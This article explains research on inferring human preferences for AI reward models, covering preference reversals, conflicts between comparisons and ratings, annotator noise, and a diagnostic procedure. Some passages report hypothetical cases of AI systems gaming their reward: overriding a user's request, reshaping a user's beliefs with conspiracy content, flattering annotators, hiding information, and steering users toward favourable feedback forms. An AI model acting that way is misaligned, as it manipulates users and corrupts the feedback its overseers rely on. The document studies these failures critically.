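| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ruth |
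|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual answers whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each answer she gave, 0 for any other | She wanted to give exactly these answers |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each answer she gave, 0 for any other | She wanted to avoid these answers and always failed |
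| Chooses accurately but overprices large prizes | Higher for the P-bet | She prefers the P-bet |
| The previous planner, reversed | Higher for the dollar bet | She prefers the dollar bet but pursues the opposite of what she wants |

Only the fourth row resembles an explanation an economist would offer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations are probably more complex than the absurd ones, because they have to include how strong each bias is and when it operates, but this part of the argument is a conjecture. The rest depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation had the shortest program.

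The result still allows for learning what people want. People judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation alone can't supply these. Examples include "direct choices are unbiased" and "the units of an answer shouldn't affect what a ticket is worth". Engineers can defend such assumptions, but they need grounds beyond the training data.

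### Modelling the errors

Inference can work quite well with a suitable assumption. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and impatience together. In their model of impatience, a reward that is *t* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kt*) of its full value, where *k* measures how impatient the person is. Someone who discounts this way might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

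In one simulation, a walker prefers a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. Over three trips, the walker goes to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. A model that allows only for random error infers a preference for doughnuts. The model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations for similar behaviour, and explanations based on temptation received the highest ratings. This is good evidence that the model's inferences about others roughly match people's, but it can't show that the inferred preference is the true one, since someone could regard the wish for a doughnut at the shop door as equally genuine.

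Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that biased behaviour can reveal more about a reward than perfectly rational behaviour. If Omar always picks the better of two options, his choices show which is better but not by how much. If he sometimes errs, as in the Bradley-Terry model, picking the better option 70% of the time indicates that it is slightly better, and picking it 95% of the time indicates that it is much better.

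Chan and colleagues tested several biases in simulations, where they knew the true reward. In one simulation, a driver planned three, five or seven steps ahead and had one of four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever their reward, so an observer trying to infer the reward from their behavior learned almost nothing (0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.39). Short-sighted drivers who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, while the others merged, so the observer learned more, gaining 0.70 units from those who planned three steps ahead.

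These gains require the observer to know about the bias. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming only random error. But treating a systematically biased person's errors as random could produce worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour. This is a serious concern for reward modelling, which usually assumes that errors are random.

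Chan and colleagues' result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, though, because they told the observer in their simulations which bias to expect. They used simulated people because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward. If a researcher asked people to report it, the reports might be biased too. Ruth's prices are hard to use because her brother doesn't know exactly how naming a price changes the weight she gives to the prize. If he did, they could be very informative.

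*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more principled source of assumptions. AI systems would assume that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and mental capacity. This rules out many absurd explanations, such as that Ruth always does the opposite of what she wants. It also gives more weight to answers that people thought about for longer.

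Resource rationality narrows the options for interpreting preference reversals, but it doesn't settle whether Ruth's price or her choice should count as her preference. The price could be a sensible estimate and the choice an equally sensible shortcut.

### What each proposal would train

The welfare proposals make different normative assumptions, so each gives engineers a different target. They also differ on what the system should do when the target doesn't favour any output.

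| Target | What engineers train | What the system does where the target is silent |
|---|---|---|
| One privileged protocol | A reward model fitted to one kind of answer, such as comparisons | The question rarely arises, because the model scores every output |
| Answers without misunderstandings | A reward model fitted only to answers that pass tests of understanding | It asks again or relies on similar cases |
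| A partial order or an interval | A separate reward model for each protocol, which together rank an output higher only if they agree | It keeps to a default or shows the user both options |
| A latent reward | One reward model, with a bias model for each protocol | It asks a question that would separate the rewards that still fit |
| Outcomes or reflective endorsement | A model that predicts how people will fare, or what they would endorse after reflection | It waits for more evidence or uses a short-term measure |
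| No fixed reward | A system that follows standards for its role and treats preferences as evidence | It explains the options and leaves the decision to the user |

A privileged protocol is the easiest target to implement, and it suits a system whose task resembles the question people were asked. Comparisons, for example, roughly suit an assistant that picks one of several draft answers. But engineers may use the reward for something the protocol doesn't measure. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between two outputs reflects how reliably people prefer one to the other, which may not be how much better it is. If one answer differs from another only by an obvious spelling mistake, the clean version might win 99% of comparisons, a reward difference of 4.6. If one answer gives safe medical advice and the other contains a subtle but dangerous error, the safe version might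 win only 60%, a difference of 0.41. A system that maximises total reward across many questions would gain far more from fixing the spelling mistake than from fixing the medical error.

Engineers can sometimes remove the conflict without privileging either protocol by excluding responses from people who misunderstood the task. Suppose 20 of the 100 pairs of ratings came from people who thought the scale measured length, and these people put the longer answer, B, ahead by 3.9 points on average. The other 80 pairs must put A ahead by an average of 0.1 to give the overall average of 0.7 in favour of B. Dropping the 20 pairs makes the ratings favour A, as the comparisons do. But if the engineers look for misunderstandings only among ratings that contradict the comparisons, they are privileging the comparisons. People who pass a test of understanding may also want different things from those who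 fail it, so the filter can change whose preferences the model represents.

Engineers could build a partial order by training one model on comparisons and another on ratings, then ranking A above B only if both models do. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion works in a similar way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a related target for people whose preferences change. Under this target, an AI system may follow a policy only if every reward function the person might have scores the policy at least as high as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for one reward function without becoming worse for another.

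Applying this rule to elicitation modes shows how much can depend on the default. Suppose a standard reply scores 0 in both models.

| Output | Score from comparisons | Score from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reply | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Both A and B beat the standard reply in both models, so the system may use either. If the engineers improve the standard reply so that it scores 0.40 in ratings, A no longer passes and the system must pick B, although nobody's view of A or B has changed. Carroll and colleagues also note that when the reward functions disagree strongly, the only permissible policy may be to do nothing. Doing nothing can be a reasonable default for a robot, but a chatbot that refuses to answer may leave someone without help they need.

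A simpler design would use whichever model matches the current elicitation mode, but its reward would then depend on context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system trying to maximise total reward of this kind across contexts has an incentive to bring about the contexts that give the most reward. For example, an assistant that scored better in ratings than in comparisons could gain by steering users towards the rating form.

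To estimate a latent reward, the engineers need the missing third equation, which they might get from pairs of answers that have the same content but differ in length. Suppose ratings favour the longer version by 1.55 points and comparisons favour neither. If length has no value in itself, the engineers can subtract 1.55 from B's lead in the ratings, because B is longer. Both protocols then put A ahead by 0.85. The premise that length has no value in itself is a normative assumption, but it is explicit and open to challenge. If it is wrong, perhaps because people like the reassuring tone of longer answers, the corrected model will assign high confidence to a wrong estimate of what they want.

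Outcomes and later judgments have the advantage of not depending on how someone answered before the event, but an AI system can influence them. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her eventual satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises that satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant ignores her original request, and she ends up satisfied.

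Rewarding people's experience at each moment can fail in the same way. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first scores −100 by his standards at the time, but it changes him so that each later one scores 100. The total becomes positive at the third, so a system that plans at least that far ahead will keep showing them. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles rewarding later judgments, because annotators judge an output after reading it. The system can then increase its reward by flattering them or hiding information.

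Fixing the reward function at the start doesn't reliably prevent such influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that maximises his initial reward function urges him to become one. He does, and hates it, but the assistant keeps urging him to be a poet because it still scores his life by the original function. The same risk applies to a privileged protocol and to a latent reward. Whichever target they pick, engineers who expect a system to change its users therefore have to decide which changes are acceptable.

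### The case against preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against the idea that an AI system should satisfy a fixed set of preferences. They think people construct preferences from their values and reasons, which carry more information than a ranking does. In their model, a person evaluates the options by each value separately, weighs the values against one another where possible, and then decides. The weighing depends on context and may leave some options unranked. This resembles Thoma's reading of Ruth's conflicting answers.

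Learning a single reward assumes that people can always weigh their values against one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this assumption for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. They object to extending it to a general assistant that helps someone in many contexts over a long period. The person's preferences will differ between contexts and change over time, and those preferences don't determine which of them should prevail.

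Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether annotators express their own preferences at all. Ruth's choice of a ticket concerned her own benefit, but an annotator usually judges how well a reply follows instructions or whether it is harmful. They call these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. On this view, reinforcement learning from human feedback already trains systems to meet standards for a role, and annotators' answers are evidence about how to apply those standards.

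They propose that the explicit target for a general assistant should be the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should agree on. Such an assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and recognises that some choices are hard. It helps the user make an informed decision without trying to optimise their life. It also respects other people's interests and may refuse to harm them. Engineers can train for this with human judgments about good assistance or with written principles, while the system estimates each user's preferences separately. If Ruth's brother sent such an assistant to the lottery office, it would call her to explain the conflict before picking a ticket.

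Other recent work supports parts of this argument. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that a target based only on satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that reinforcement learning from human feedback treats a deep moral commitment the same as a superficial preference. Both points count against treating a reward model's score as a measure of everything that matters to someone, though neither shows that preferences are useless as evidence.

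A numerical model of preferences doesn't need a single reward. The model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) represents preferences with embeddings (lists of numbers) instead of one score per output, so it can reproduce cycles. It also outperformed Bradley-Terry reward models on several benchmarks. But predicting a cycle accurately doesn't determine which output the system should choose. One method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of outputs that nothing else beats more than half the time. For Ruth's original cycle of the P-bet, the dollar bet and $9.50, this means picking each with a probability of one third, which is a poor substitute for finding out which one she wants.

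Critics doubt that the norms for a role are easier to learn than values. A system that applied norms literally could follow their wording and still defeat their purpose. To follow them sensibly, it would need to understand what people care about, which is much of what value learning was supposed to provide. Human norms also rely on the habits and limitations of the people who follow them, and may work badly for a system that lacks these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that existing roles come with a lot of guidance, and that a system can ask when a norm is unclear. This reply is more convincing for an assistant that books travel than for one that advises on major life decisions.

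Another problem is who sets the standards. A majority could agree on norms that harm a minority, while requiring unanimity might leave almost nothing to train on. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", objects to preference-based targets for a different reason, arguing that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies towards dysfunction. If so, a standard that only records what most people accept could have the same fault, even if every conflict between choices and ratings were resolved.

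Changing the target from people's preferences to a standard such as helpfulness doesn't avoid the conflict between comparisons and ratings, because engineers still have to learn from people what meets the standard. Annotators might say that A is the more helpful of two answers but give B a higher rating for helpfulness. If the standard were truth, engineers could check the facts to see which judgment was mistaken, but there may be no such check for helpfulness, so they would still need a reason to trust one kind of judgment more than the other.

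## What language-model feedback shows, and how to collect it

The more often comparisons and ratings of AI outputs conflict, the more often engineers need such a reason. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) made an early measurement of this in *Peering Through Preferences*. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. For 500 pairs of these responses, some human annotators picked the better response or called the two equal, while others rated each response separately from 1 to 7. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, did both tasks for 42,000 pairs.

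The researchers converted the ratings into preferences by counting the higher-rated response as the winner. The two protocols then disagreed on 59.4% of pairs for people and 58% for the AI annotator. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the other way round, but its tables show which is which.)

### What counts as a disagreement

| Result | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same result under both protocols | 40.6% | 42.0% |
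| Tie under one protocol only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements involve a tie under one protocol but not the other. Two responses that both get a 6 count as tied, even if the annotator could easily choose between them. GPT-3.5-Turbo also compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its choice changed with the order. Only the last row contains preference reversals, in which one response wins the comparison and the other gets the higher rating. Still, among pairs with a winner under both protocols, 34% were reversals for people and 38% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

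The human figures can't show that anyone contradicted themselves, because 13 people did the ratings and 13 others did the comparisons. Four people judged each item, and the researchers combined the answers of three. To measure ordinary disagreement, they compared the fourth person's comparisons with the majority of the other three and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the two protocols agree 63.1% of the time (40.6% plus half of 45.0%), so changing the protocol produced about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. Two panels of three should agree more often than a panel and one person, so the protocol may have had some effect, but the 59.4% of cases where the protocols differed mostly reflects ties and differences between people.

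The AI annotator provides a cleaner comparison because one model did both tasks. Its successor, GPT-4, still gave inconsistent answers across the two tasks on 50% of pairs, counting ties.

Bansal and colleagues also tried a third protocol, in which annotators rated both responses side by side. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, so seeing the responses together may matter as much as having to pick one. In one example, annotators who compared two responses found one dull and preferred the denser one, but annotators who rated them separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

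### Training and evaluating with the same protocol

Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons and another on its ratings. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Human annotators compared these picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how much higher the win rate against DaVinci-003 was for each reward model's picks than for a randomly drawn Alpaca response.

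| Reward model trained on | Gain when people compare | Gain when people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |
| Ratings | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |

The paper concludes that evaluation favours whichever model was trained on the same protocol, but its results clearly show this only for comparisons. When people compare, training on comparisons looks twice as good, but when they rate, training on ratings leads by just 0.7 points, or about four instructions out of 553. Still, a team that evaluated only by comparison would have decided to train on comparisons, while a team that evaluated by rating would have found little difference.

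### Later work on AI judges

The conflict also appears in later AI judges. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents judges that give a response the lower score but prefer it in a direct comparison, and judges whose comparisons form cycles. Coarse and noisy scores explain some of this. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judges rate the same responses ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common score. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored GPT-4's preferred response strictly higher in only 50.1% of cases, with every tie counted as a failure.

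Comparisons can be a worse guide than separate scores. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), distracting features swayed AI judges more when they compared responses than when they scored each one separately. The judges also tended to pick a winner between responses of equal quality instead of calling a tie.

Much of the inconsistency concerns pairs that are close in quality, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that these pairs often matter least for recovering a ranking. Bansal and colleagues also found that pairs with conflicting answers were closer in quality than the rest.

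### How stable people's judgments are

Some of the conflict between protocols is probably noise, because people often change their answers even when the same protocol is repeated. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of those where their first preference was slight.

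In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had one group read two responses to each of 100 prompts and another group hear the same responses in a synthetic voice. About nine people in each group rated each response from 1 to 100. The same response had the higher average rating in both groups for 53 prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

Some of this is noise, since agreement was higher on prompts with a clear winner. A single person's ratings were also unreliable. Their intraclass correlation, the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from the raters or chance, was 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio. Averaging the ratings of about nine people raised it to 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio. But the format also shifted preferences on particular prompts by more than chance would explain, and the direction of the shift varied by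 prompt.

Participants also picked a winner or declared a tie after rating each pair. When they picked a winner, their two ratings differed by an average of 42 points for text and 28 for audio. Engineers who used the same cutoff for text and audio to turn ratings into choices would therefore record too many ties for audio.

Whether the format is a frame depends on the product. If users will hear an assistant's answers, the voice is part of what they receive, so judgments of written text are about a different option. Engineers then have a reason to prefer the audio judgments, regardless of which group was more consistent.

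People may also change their judgments because they have learned something. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Sproul and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their conversations with AI systems right away and again after related activity, such as booking a trip. Across 71 follow-ups, trust fell more often than it rose, and participants often attributed the changes to having checked the answer. The sample is tiny, but a second rating given after such a check reflects more than noise.

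### Annotators who defend a choice they didn't make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that asking annotators to explain their choices is a good way to check them. Fifty people each made 20 comparisons between AI responses. For four of these, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had selected it, and asked them why. In 91% of the 200 swapped trials, the explanation didn't mention the swap. One participant praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

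Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, but they probably noticed some of those. Some of their explanations fitted the original choice, and 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps, nine of them only in the final questionnaire. The result still shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. It doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary labels are wrong, because the original choices may have been sound and annotation software doesn't normally swap them.

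Wu told fifteen AI judges, in a similar way, that they had picked the other response. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but some relied on rereading their own reasons. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when it had given a choice without reasons. When the experimenter instead argued openly for the other response, the median judge gave in 91% of the time.

Finally, Wu trained reward models on a public dataset after swapping some of its labels at random. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered one model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy fell so little because it measures only which response scores higher, and random swaps can shrink a response's lead without reversing it. For example, if 70% of people prefer A and the researcher swaps a fifth of the labels, A still wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons, though its fitted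 lead shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49.

Swapping the labels of the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while swapping those of the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Close pairs may therefore matter a great deal for training a reward model, even if they matter little for ranking whole systems.

### Does filtering remove error or people?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that engineers should check whether annotators' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of answer:

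- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference on the matter but answers anyway. Engineers should drop it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference depends on what seemed relevant at the time. Engineers should interpret it cautiously and improve the question.
- A measurement artifact reflects a fault in the process, such as careless reading. Engineers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
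- A genuine preference stays much the same over time and across wordings. Engineers can train on it.

The proposed diagnostics are to repeat a question later, reword it, change the order of the options, and ask several questions about the same value. None of these would reveal that two annotators consistently take "helpful" to mean different things, such as informative and comforting.

The researchers tried the first check on PRISM, a public dataset of ratings. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical exchange at least 15 points differently on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference that was still forming. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent ratings. Repetition showed that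 the ratings were unstable but not why, so the researchers relied partly on subject matter to classify them. They counted an unstable rating of a greeting as a non-attitude and usually counted an unstable rating of a controversial reply as constructed.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts differed only in wording, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. Filtering out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper's abstract presents this gap as the effect of filtering, but if both halves gave equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only 6.6 points.

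The filter would therefore make the data stricter about harm, which is an improvement only if the lower ratings were errors. They could be errors, because careless answers tend towards the middle of the scale, which lowers the average for very harmful prompts. But the less consistent annotators may instead be more permissive. A ceiling effect could also contribute to the link between consistency and high ratings, since someone who rates almost everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent.

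Mild prompts could help separate these explanations, because carelessness should raise the ratings of prompts most people find harmless, while a permissive outlook should not. If the less consistent annotators rate mild prompts low as well, filtering them out probably removes a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so the filter wouldn't remove an easily recognised group. They leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

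### Asking how much better one answer is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, propose collecting valuations as well as choices. They prove that choices between responses can't always identify the best model. Suppose model 1 answers a medical question better and model 2 answers a question about style better. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about style, so they prefer different models. Any method that uses only their comparisons must pick the same model for both developers and will be wrong for one.

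To collect the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The annotators reported that stating an amount took 6 to 10% longer than only choosing between the responses. The training method fits rewards so that the difference *r*(*y*′) − *r*(*y*) is as close as possible to the stated payment for moving from *y* to *y*′.

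In one test, annotators also said which of two models they preferred overall, where the models differed on only three prompts. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on choices. In full-scale training, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% for payments and 51.1% for choices), but the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8% when responses were weighted by willingness to pay. The payment-trained model did worse on style, at 55.6% against 66.7% for the choice-trained model.

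The weighted result has the same weakness as the evaluations by Bansal and colleagues, because the model is evaluated with the same kind of answer used to train it. The test with whole models is better evidence because the overall preference was a separate judgment.

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that, with enough data, their method finds the best model, but the proof assumes that stated payments equal true differences in value. The research on preference reversals gives good reason to doubt that assumption. One check is whether the payments add up. If an annotator would pay $2 to move from A to B and $3 to move from B to C, they should be willing to pay $5 to move from A to C. If they say $3, their answers don't measure differences on a single scale.

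### Changing the annotators to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, take almost the opposite approach by trying to make people's choices fit the assumptions of the algorithm that will learn from them. Their participants compared short paths in a driving game, where the vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. An algorithm might assume people judge a path by the points it earns, called its partial return, or by regret, which is how far its moves fall short of the best ones available.

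Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from its destination. Path A takes three moves to collect two coins and ends seven moves away, while path B goes straight towards the destination for three moves. A earns −1 point and B earns −3, so A has the higher partial return. But with no more coins to collect, A leads to a final score of 42 and B to 44, so B has the lower regret.

The researchers tried to steer people towards one measure or the other in several ways.

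| Intervention | People per group | Fit with partial return | Fit with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the measure for each path | 39 to 43 | Better | Better |
| Train people to use the measure | 10 | Better | Better |
| Train them in one game and test them in another | 10 | Better | No clear change |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly better | Any change could be chance |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about either immediate outcomes or good decision-making. In most of the experiments, the algorithm also learned a more accurate reward from the steered choices. But when people were trained to use partial return, the algorithm learned a worse reward, even though their choices fitted that model much better.

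So a better fit doesn't guarantee better measurement. In the game, the researchers could tell whether measurement had improved because they could check the learned reward against the point values they had taught everyone. The training also clarified which question people should answer, much as explaining the selling procedure would for Ruth. For helpfulness, engineers have no known values to check against. If they taught annotators always to rate their chosen response higher, the two protocols would agree perfectly, but the engineers would learn nothing new about which response was better.

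*Constructive Alignment* describes eliciting preferences as an intervention in how they form. A team can test how strong that intervention is in the way Ruth's brother could test her revisions, by starting from each kind of answer in turn. It would train one group of raters to change their ratings to match their comparisons, and another to change their comparisons to match their ratings. If each group ends up with the ranking its trainers started from, the training has produced the agreement between ratings and comparisons.

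### A working procedure

A team can check for these problems without collecting every judgment twice. Most of the steps below need only a subsample.

1. Ask the same annotators to compare and separately rate about 200 pairs, in random order, and allow ties in both modes. If one mode produces far more ties than the other, the scale is too coarse or the tie option means different things, and the team should fix this before it counts disagreements.

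2. Repeat items in each mode after a few days, with the order of the responses reversed. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this and also included pairs of identical responses to catch inattention. Its annotators never moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. If repeated answers agree only about half the time, there is no stable preference in that mode to reconcile with the other.

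3. Estimate how much disagreement noise would produce. Leave out ties, and let *a* be the chance that a comparison gives the annotator's usual answer. Two comparisons then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², so repeat agreement of 68% implies that *a* is 0.8. If ratings repeat 82% of the time, the same formula gives *b* = 0.9. With one stable preference and independent errors, the two modes should agree *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = 74% of the time. For 200 pairs, sampling error is about 6 points either way, so agreement of 60% would suggest a real conflict. The formula treats all pairs as equally hard, so the team should also check close and clear pairs separately. If repeat agreement falls as the delay grows, annotators were probably remembering their answers, and the estimate of noise is too low.

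4. Diagnose the remaining conflict by changing one thing at a time. The team could have annotators rate responses side by side, match the responses for length, or explain the scale again. If side-by-side ratings agree with the comparisons, the cause is probably seeing both responses and not the act of giving a number. A diagnosis has failed if it can't predict which new pairs will produce a conflict.

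5. State which answers to exclude and why, before looking at which responses the exclusions would favour. The same tests should apply to both modes. The team should publish the number of exclusions and the average answers before and after. If the exclusions move the average in one direction, as they would in PluriHarms, the team needs evidence that they removed errors and not a point of view.

6. Train a model under each target that is still defensible, such as one on comparisons, one on ratings, and one that ranks responses only where the two agree. The amount of data should be the same for each where possible. The team should also train each model more than once from different random starts. If two runs on the same target differ as much as runs on different targets, the comparison shows only training noise.

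7. Report where the models differ, including the kinds of prompt on which they pick different responses. Evaluate every model under both protocols and by some measure that trained none of them, such as fact-checking or users' judgments after they have acted on the answers. If each model wins only under its own protocol, the evaluation hasn't shown which is better. Similar accuracy scores shouldn't reassure the team either, because models with similar scores can still disagree on the close pairs, where the choice of target matters most.
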